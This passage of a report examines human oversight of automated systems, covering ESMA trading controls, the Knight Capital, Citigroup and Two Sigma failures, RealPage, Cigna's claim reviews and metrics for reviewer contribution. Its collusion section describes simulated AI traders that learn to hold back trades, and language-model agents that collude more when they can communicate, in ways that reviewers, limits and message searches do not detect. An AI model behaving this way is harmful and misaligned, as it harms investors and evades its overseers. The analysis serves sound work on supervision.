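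ESMA divides these controls into hard blocks, which are mandatory, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot lift it alone or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may continue. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as entering the order again. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", so it may help against the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among users of its coding agent. However, a trader who sees many warnings a day could also learn to retype orders without thinking.

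Firms may send an order that a limit has blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. The execution throttle also requires a human decision, because it disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If that person does so without finding the cause, the fault resumes.

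The hardest decision is probably how tight to make the limits. If a strategy normally trades $8 million a day, a limit of $10 million will occasionally block legitimate trades on busy days, while a limit of $500 million will block almost nothing and miss most errors. The trading desk bears the cost of blocked trades, so it will tend to argue for looser limits. ESMA wants trading, risk management and compliance staff to set the limits together, document their reasons with quantitative data, and count how often each limit trips. Like a low override rate, a count of zero is ambiguous, because either the algorithm has behaved well or the limit is too loose to catch anything. Firms can find out which by testing the limit with orders it should block.

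### Real-time monitoring

Once an order is on the exchange, Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm that sent it and a risk function independent of that trader to monitor the algorithm. In ESMA's view, neither the head of the trading desk nor the IT department counts as independent, because the head of the desk is too close to the traders and the IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them.

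Software has to alert monitoring staff within five seconds of unexpected trading by an algorithm. The staff have no fixed deadline but must act "as soon as possible" after the alert. They might cancel some orders, switch off one algorithm or withdraw from the market in an orderly way. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the staff at all times, and the firm has to test its contact procedures periodically.

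Staff may dismiss a serious alert that comes after many harmless ones, just as reviewers miss rare errors. A trader whose bonus depends on the strategy may also be reluctant to interrupt it. The risk officer has no bonus at stake but usually knows the strategy less well, and may accept the trader's assurance that everything is fine, in which case having a second person monitor the strategy adds very little.

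### The kill switch and post-trade checks

Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Otherwise, it might have to stop all its trading to stop one faulty program.

Cancelling an algorithm's open orders doesn't reverse the trades it has already made. If the algorithm has sent $300 million of buy orders and 80 percent of them have gone through, the kill switch cancels the remaining $60 million and leaves the firm owning $240 million of shares it didn't want. Cancelling can also increase the firm's risk. Suppose an algorithm buys shares and places an order to sell a related contract, to protect the firm if the market falls. If someone cancels all open orders after the purchase but before the sale, the firm keeps the shares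 without the protection.

Staff may therefore hesitate, especially if nobody has told them when they may use the kill switch. RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on its use, a way of shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and a plan for managing any remaining positions. Exchanges also have their own controls. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion standard, requires trading venues to set out their members' duty to operate a kill switch. ESMA warns firms not to rely solely on an exchange's limits.

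After the 100 shares change hands, software adds them to the firm's total exposure, which the firm must be able to calculate in real time. The firm also compares its own trading log with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses. This can catch errors that the earlier controls miss, such as an algorithm that fails to record its own purchases and so keeps buying. A separate system searches for signs of market manipulation, but its alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day. By then, people can correct a position, report what happened and switch off the algorithm, but those on the other side of its trades may already have lost money.

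### Two seconds or sixty

If the algorithm that placed the $5,000 order develops a fault and sends 1,000 such orders a second, all of them purchases that go through, it will spend $5 million a second.

| What stops the algorithm | Time | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit of $10 million | 2 seconds | 2,000 | $10 million |
| A person who acts the instant a five-second alert appears | 5 seconds | 5,000 | $25 million |
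| A person who needs a minute to react | 60 seconds | 60,000 | $300 million |

The automatic limit reduces the exposure to a thirtieth of what it would be if a person took a minute to respond. Even a person who reacted instantly would let through two and a half times as much as the limit if the alert arrived at the last permitted moment. A minute is fairly quick for someone who has to read the alert, rule out a harmless explanation and find the right control. In 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes.

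These figures are the firm's exposure, not its losses. If the firm resells the shares for 1 percent less than it paid, it loses $100,000 in the first case and $3 million in the last. The actual gap between the buying and selling prices would probably be wider, because buying $300 million of shares in a minute pushes the price up, and selling them pushes it back down.

The result depends on which limit the firm has chosen. A maximum order value of $1 million would not stop any of these orders. A message limit of 100 a second would slow the purchases to $500,000 a second, so the person who reacts after a minute would stop them at $30 million, far less than without the limit.

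A limit's effectiveness also depends on what it counts. Article 15 requires firms to include orders in the total as soon as they send them. If the software counted only confirmed trades and each confirmation took one second, another $5 million of orders would go out before the $10 million limit took effect. A limit on the firm's net position could fail if the faulty algorithm alternated between buying and selling. The firm's position would never exceed $5,000, but if it lost $5 on each pair of trades, it would lose $150,000 in a minute.

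This protection still depends on people's decisions. Someone set the limit at $10 million rather than $100 million, and someone has to decide when the algorithm may restart. If they restart it without fixing the fault, it will send another $10 million of orders in two seconds.

### When staff cannot say why the system trades

Suppose the firm's algorithm buys whenever a share falls 1 percent below its hourly average. If the firm replaces it with a model trained on past trading or a language model that processes news, the $10 million limit still works the same way, because it applies to orders regardless of the reasons for them.

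Trading algorithms are harder to monitor when they use a language model instead of a simple rule. If an algorithm designed to buy shares only below their average price buys one above it, the trader knows that it is broken. If a language model suddenly buys heavily, it may have misread a headline or found something the trader overlooked. The trader is therefore less able to tell errors from good trades, which signal detection theory calls lower sensitivity. Waiting for an explanation risks a large loss, but stopping the system whenever it does something surprising gives up much of the reason for using it. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, since it can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what led to the trade.

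RTS 6 does not mention AI, but it requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. The word "adequately" is open to interpretation, because a firm could probably explain what data a model uses and how it has behaved in tests, but not why the model bought a particular share.

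A language model can respond differently to the same news on two occasions, so a successful test is weaker evidence of what it will do next. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a model or replacing an outside supplier. A firm that uses another company's model remains fully responsible for the trading and must be able to suspend the system without that company's consent.

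At some firms AI produces only a signal, such as "buy 10,000 shares", and a conventional algorithm turns it into orders, often with no human intervention. Even if that algorithm has been thoroughly tested, it may carry out a signal for 10 million shares that came from a misread decimal point. ESMA therefore wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set pre-trade limits, but it does not ask them to have a person approve each signal.

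The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the detailed human oversight requirements it sets for AI used in hiring do not apply to trading. The EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

Each firm's limits also protect mainly that firm. If 50 firms use similar models and each has a limit of $10 million, the same headline could lead each of them to sell $9 million of shares. The market would then have to absorb $450 million of sales, although no firm had reached its limit and staff at each firm saw an ordinary trade.

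### Warnings from central banks and regulators

Central banks have concentrated on this last problem, known as herding. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time but would watch for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in April 2026. She said the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

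Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech given that June, arguing that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. A few days earlier, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi, had also said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation.

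The warnings became more specific in November, when Hall said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, which is how easily investors can buy or sell without moving the price (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee then examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

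These warnings are mostly about the future. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Simulated agents may behave differently from those that firms eventually use, but evidence from real markets might not come until there is a crash.

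SEC Chairman Atkins has put more emphasis on leaving room for innovation. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he recalled that the SEC gave electronic trading systems space to develop in the late 1990s and issued targeted guidance before it wrote a framework for them. US brokers that trade with AI still have to follow the market access rule, because it covers their orders however they generate them.

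Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch could contain herding that no single firm can see. But a false alarm would do much more harm than one at a single firm, where everyone else can go on trading, because a market-wide stop would also prevent investors from selling when they urgently need to.

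## Trading and pricing failures under weak supervision

When an automated trading system fails badly, regulators can often use the firm's records to reconstruct, minute by minute, what its staff saw. Knight Capital and Citigroup both employed people to watch their trading and had some automatic limits. Staff at each firm saw signs of trouble early, but faulty orders continued for about 45 minutes at Knight and 14 at Citigroup.

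### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so it no longer stopped Power Peg's orders. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

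In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on its router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new software reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the software to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

| Time in New York | What the system did | What staff could see |
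|---|---|---|
| From 8:01 | Reported errors in orders for early trading | 97 automatic emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", which staff generally did not read because Knight had not designed them as alerts |
| 9:30 | The eighth server began sending orders without end | A rapidly growing position in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order |
| Next 45 minutes | Turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks | A monitoring tool that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

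Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. The technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they undid the latest change, a sensible first guess when a system breaks, by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The fault was on the one server that had never received the new software, and after the removal the other seven started running Power Peg too.

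Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew steadily, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected the router at any time, but the firm had no procedures for a serious incident. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, an engineer who shuts off a broker's order router at the busiest time of day takes a considerable personal risk.

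Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not reveal that one was missing. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

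### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's failure began when a trader in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a trade with a client. The usual tool for building a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the resulting basket was worth $444 billion.

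The trader checked the value, but a price feed was down that morning and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. This was only the mistaken entry with a minus sign, and other fields showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and chose to override them without reading the whole list. The warning about the basket's total value did not give the value, because the system lacked the market data to find it. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

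| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system blocked part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders on arrival | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended other orders during trading | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the basket. The selling algorithm also reduced the damage because it was designed to spread sales over the day.

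The people supposed to monitor the algorithm contributed much less. The usual team was on leave and had handed its duties at 8:48 to a desk that normally looked after outside clients' orders. In the six seconds from 8:56:40, that desk received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them. When European markets fell, the desk answered clients' questions about the fall, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

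The trader discovered the error at 9:07 in a different system, which measured the desk's actual exposure. It showed a bet of $800 million against the market, when the trader expected a bet of about $1.1 billion on the market rising. This was the first figure the trader had checked that did not depend on rereading the original order. The order was cancelled at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million.

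The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, even though the trader had approved a confirmation that showed the correct total. The PRA, the UK's banking regulator, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The FCA's main criticism was that the London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. In March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved 5 percent. It raised the threshold to 15 percent and did not review the change for two years.

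Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. This limit would have stopped the basket of 2 May, but a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times the size of the intended trade, could still pass. Citigroup also cut the limit for each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, which helps stop such baskets.

### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

The program at the centre of the 2010 flash crash followed its user's instructions. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructs the day. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its algorithm was set to target 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

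This rule would be harmless in a calm market, but panic increases trading volume. If 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, the algorithm's target for the next minute is to sell 900. If volume rises to 50,000, the target becomes 4,500, just when buyers are hardest to find. Much of the volume that afternoon also came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm responded to this volume as if the market could absorb much more selling.

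At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and rose by almost 4 percent in about three minutes. The algorithm kept selling during the recovery and finished the whole sale in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours, using traders and algorithms that considered price and time.

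The company's traders could see the price fall and presumably could have stopped the program. They would have found it much harder to see that the rising volume was mostly the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The exchange's control stopped the fall in five seconds without anyone having to work this out. The two regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

The pause covered only the futures contracts. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some briefly traded for a cent. There is also dispute over how much of the crash the one sale explains. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash.

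### Two Sigma and the unlocked models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to predict how securities will perform and trades on the predictions. By March 2019, employees had recognised that the models had weaknesses that could harm clients' returns, including poor control over who could change the models. The firm did not deal with these weaknesses until August 2023, more than four years later.

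In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) identifies the employee as Jian Wu and alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Prosecutors have also charged Wu, whom the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* describes as a fugitive. No court has ruled on these allegations.

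The firm settled its own case in January 2025. It had repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, according to the SEC (2025). The SEC also charged it with breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers.

A trader watching Two Sigma's orders would have been unlikely to notice the problem, because an altered model can send orders of a normal size at normal prices. Nobody therefore had a reason to use a kill switch, although it would have worked. The alterations also undermined any earlier approval, because reviewers had signed off on a different version of the model from the one that was trading. Two Sigma had more than four years to restrict access to the models, which would have cost very little compared with what it eventually paid.

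### What carries over to systems that learn

Knight's router, Citigroup's selling algorithm and the program behind the 2010 sale all followed fixed rules. Detailed official accounts of failures mostly concern such software, partly because, as Breeden noted, trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks. Automatic limits apply to orders regardless of what produced them, so the limits missing at Knight and Citigroup would matter just as much for a machine-learning system.

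Knight's technology team made the problem worse while searching for its cause, even though Power Peg was a piece of code that an engineer could find and delete. A learned model that starts trading badly could be harder to repair because it may have no faulty line of code. Staff therefore need permission to disconnect it before they understand what is wrong. Going back to an earlier version may also be unsafe, because that version learned from older data. A firm that has not tested it recently knows no more about how it will trade today than Knight knew about Power Peg.

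The Two Sigma case may be the closest to the problems of learned systems, because a learned system's behaviour depends heavily on stored numbers. Someone can change that behaviour by altering a few of the numbers, without adding code that a colleague would find suspicious. A firm can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved model and checking that the model in use still matches it. This does not work for a system that keeps learning while it trades, since its numbers are supposed to change.

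The failures at Knight and Citigroup were obvious once someone looked in the right place, but a machine-learning system could cause harm even when each of its orders looks sensible.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Suppose two funds both know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the funds buy | Final price | First fund earns | Second fund earns |
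|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 shares | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 shares | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| The first buys 4,000, the second 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The two funds earn the most combined if both hold back, but each can earn more by buying 4,000 shares, whatever the other does. Competition should therefore lead both to buy 4,000. If both hold back, the investors who sell to them get $106 a share instead of $108, and the price ends up further from the true value.

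In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs would learn to trade less aggressively without being told to. They simulated a market with a few well-informed traders, other investors who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who sets the price. Each informed trader was a separate program that used Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error learning method. The programs could not communicate, and each was designed to maximize only its own profit.

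In every round, a program sees the asset's current true value, along with the true value and the price from the previous round. It chooses how much to trade, then updates its estimate of how good that choice is in that situation:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the amount with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. These random choices become rarer as it learns.

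Dou and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. When other investors did little random trading, the programs averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 simulations. At that level, each fund in the two-fund example would earn $17,500, compared with $16,000 under competition and $18,000 in a cartel.

The programs reached such profits in two ways. In the first, which occurred when prices were informative, they learned to use the price to detect a rival that traded too aggressively. A fund that expects $106 and sees $107 can infer that the other fund bought more than 3,000 shares. In the simulations, an unusually large price move led all the programs to trade aggressively for a while, which removed the extra profit, before they returned to holding back. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial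 intelligence".

When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for this to work. The programs still held back, this time because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large trade earns $10 on average and a small one earns $8, and α is 0.1. If one large trade happens to lose $60, the estimate for large trades falls from 10 to 3 (ignoring future profit). The program then switches to small trades and may hardly ever try a large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If the large trade instead happens to earn $80, the estimate rises to 17. The program keeps making large trades, and their ordinary results bring the estimate back down to about 10. Dou and colleagues call this flaw "artificial stupidity", although it raised the programs' profits. It also made prices less accurate.

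A person who reviewed these programs' orders would find nothing wrong. Pre-trade controls would not block the orders either, because the programs harm other investors by trading too little. A risk officer might even welcome the smaller positions. A search for messages between the firms would find none. If a supervisor asked why the program bought only 3,000 shares, the correct answer would be that smaller trades had done better in the past.

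### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair, especially for the second mechanism, a learning bias, which Dou and colleagues concede may not count as collusion in the stricter sense used in some earlier research. They define collusion by its results: traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating from the shared behavior.

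The choice of word matters legally because competition authorities usually look for communication or evidence of shared intent, but the investor receives $106 instead of $108 whichever word is used.

A more serious doubt is whether real programs would have time to learn this behaviour. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during US trading hours, 20 million rounds would take over three years, and a real market would change considerably by then. Firms that trade every millisecond, or train their programs in a simulated market beforehand, could complete the rounds much faster. The programs also colluded less when more informed traders took part, and real markets often have many. The simulations are good evidence that trading programs can learn to hold back without instructions, but they don't show that any currently do so on an exchange.

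Language models may behave differently from these simpler programs. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on market design, describes simulated auctions in which AI sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Some models were more prone to collude than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed the agents' behaviour. A supervisor may therefore be able to partly influence agents through instructions, but the same instruction may not work for every model.

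### RealPage and the recommended rent

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords, and a property manager can usually accept or reject each recommendation. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and occupancy, and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

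According to the complaint, accepting a recommendation was easier than rejecting one. Managers could turn on automatic acceptance within chosen limits. A manager who wanted a different price had to give a reason, and a RealPage pricing adviser could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. If this account is accurate, the managers had the formal power to set rents but faced the incentives that lead reviewers elsewhere to approve too much.

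A high rejection rate would not prove that managers set rents independently. Suppose a manager who would have asked $1,900 for an apartment sees the software's recommendation of $2,050 and settles on $2,020. The records would show a rejection, but the software appears to have raised the rent by $120. The same anchoring affects people who review scores.

Even a manager under no pressure would have trouble noticing a problem across the whole market. A manager would naturally check a recommended rent of $2,050 against the rents of similar apartments nearby. If the owners of those apartments use the same software, their rents may be high for the same reason, and the recommendation will look reasonable by comparison. The manager would need to know what rents would have been without the software, and a single building's records don't contain that information.

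The same difficulty arises in the simulated market. The supervisor of one trading program sees its orders and the market price, but not what the price would have been if every program had competed. Someone who studies months of a firm's orders has the same limitation, because the data come from only one participant. An exchange or a regulator is better placed because it can compare many firms' behaviour and examine whether prices changed after several of them adopted similar software.

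RealPage agreed to settle the Justice Department's case in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, its software may not use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least a year old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

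These terms mostly change the software and its data, which is sensible because a property manager could have detected so little. They would do less against the behaviour that Dou and colleagues simulated, because the trading programs in that study never shared private data about their trades. Each program could infer what the others were doing only from the market price, which every trader needs to see.

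## Measuring how much the person contributes

In a count of overrides, a property manager who lowers a recommended rent by $30 counts the same as one who rejects the recommendation. Most organisations will still start with such counts because they already have the records: what the system recommended, what the reviewer decided, who the reviewer was, and when they opened and closed the case. Tests that use seeded errors or randomised advice give better answers, but organisations have to set them up first.

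### Override rate

The simplest measure needs only the recommendation and the final decision in each case:

override rate = outputs changed or rejected ÷ outputs reviewed

To calculate an override rate, the organisation first has to decide which outputs count as reviewed. The hiring manager read only the 50 applications marked green out of 200 and overrode the software on 20 of them. That is 40 percent of the applications read but 10 percent of all applications. Both figures leave out the fact that the manager never overrode the software on the other 150.

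A low rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is idle. These two workplaces have the same rate:

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 15 |
| Right outputs overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mistakes left after review | 2 + 2 = 4 | 185 + 5 = 190 |

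To tell the two apart, the organisation could have someone else thoroughly re-examine 100 randomly chosen approvals. This person would probably find no wrong outputs in the first workplace and about 19 in the second.

### Review time

An organisation can also compare the time a reviewer spent on a case with the least time anyone would need to read it:

time ratio = time from opening to decision ÷ minimum reading time

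At 300 words a minute, a fast reader needs at least two minutes to read a 600-word file. A reviewer who decides in 30 seconds has a ratio of time spent to minimum reading time of 0.25, and cannot have read the whole file. A high ratio is much weaker evidence of real review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

The best-known example is the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches.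 One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Even without timestamps, the number of decisions can show that a careful review was impossible. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing each one for a minute would have taken over 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that no one is denied care because the reviews happen after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx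 is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The lawsuit is unresolved. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and broke a California law that reserves such denials for qualified professionals. The judge reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm. But a court must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, so this is not a finding about what the doctors did. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents,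 and the trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

The dispute is partly about how much a doctor needs to read. If the job is to compare two codes with a policy the doctor knows well, the minimum review time is a few seconds. A doctor could also make one judgment about 50 claims with the same mismatch, and dividing the time by 50 would then make the review look more careless than it was. But a doctor who works this way has not checked whether any patient is an exception to the policy. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. To calculate a minimum review time, an organisation therefore first has to decide what a reviewer must read.

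Average review time can hide nominal review. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each of nine cases and ten minutes on the tenth, the average is about 65 seconds. That meets a one-minute minimum even though the reviewer rushed 90 percent of the cases. The share of decisions made in less than the minimum time is a better measure.

Reversals on appeal can reveal some of rushed reviewers' mistakes, but only when somebody appeals. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed one patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of one. Cigna paid only after an independent reviewer found the test justified, seven months after the patient had it. The patient, a physician, was unusually persistent. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000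 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would review the other 285,000 again.

### Differences between reviewers and over time

If reviewers receive similar cases, large differences in their override rates suggest that the outcome depends on who reviews the case. Some variation is due to chance. For a reviewer with *n* cases and an overall override rate of *p*, its typical size is:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

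If the overall override rate is 5 percent and each reviewer has 400 cases, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Rates between roughly 3 and 7 percent could easily be chance, but a reviewer at 1 percent or 12 percent is worth investigating. That reviewer may still be doing nothing wrong. For example, a team leader who gets all the difficult cases should override more often. Assigning cases to reviewers at random rules out this explanation.

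Similar override rates do not prove that reviewers agree about individual cases. If two reviewers each override a random 5 percent of outputs, they will make the same choice in 90.5 percent of cases by luck. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree in 92 percent of cases, kappa is only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. To calculate kappa, the organisation has to give both reviewers the same cases. They should not see the software's recommendation, because two people who copy the software will agree perfectly.

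Peh and colleagues note that test graders differ in severity, and that a grader's severity can drift over time, so test organisations need to monitor it. An employer can likewise monitor the people who review an AI system's outputs by plotting their override rates and review times by hour of the shift and by month.

A trend over a year is harder to interpret than one over a shift, because the system may change too. Suppose the override rate falls from 6 to 3 percent. If the share of wrong outputs has also halved, from 8 to 4 percent, reviewers may still be catching three-quarters of them. If it has stayed at 8 percent, they now catch at most three-eighths. Even within a shift, the override rate may fall because easier cases arrive in the afternoon. An employer can check for this by shuffling the order of cases or by having reviewers judge a few of the same closed cases at different times.

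### Reliance on good and bad advice

None of these measures shows what the reviewer would have decided without the system. If reviewers record a judgment before they see the advice, and the organisation knows the right answers, it can calculate two measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- accepting good advice = wrong first views that the reviewer corrected ÷ all wrong first views followed by right advice
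- resisting bad advice = right first views that the reviewer kept ÷ all right first views followed by wrong advice

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 suspected frauds, first alone and then with the software's advice:

| Reviewer's first view | Software's advice | Cases | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | 740 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 40 |
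| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |

The reviewer accepts good advice in 120 of 160 cases (75 percent) and rejects bad advice in 40 of 60 (67 percent). The reviewer makes 800 right decisions alone and 900 with the software, but the software alone would also make 900. The reviewer therefore adds nothing to the software's total, even though both percentages look respectable. Rejecting bad advice protects 40 drivers or customers, but rejecting good advice causes 40 mistakes.

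Peh and colleagues call the software's accuracy on its own the "AI floor". Here the floor is 90 percent, so 90 percent accuracy from a person using the software is no evidence that the person contributed anything. Someone who always copies the software would accept all of its good advice and resist none of its bad advice, so an organisation has to report how often people do each.

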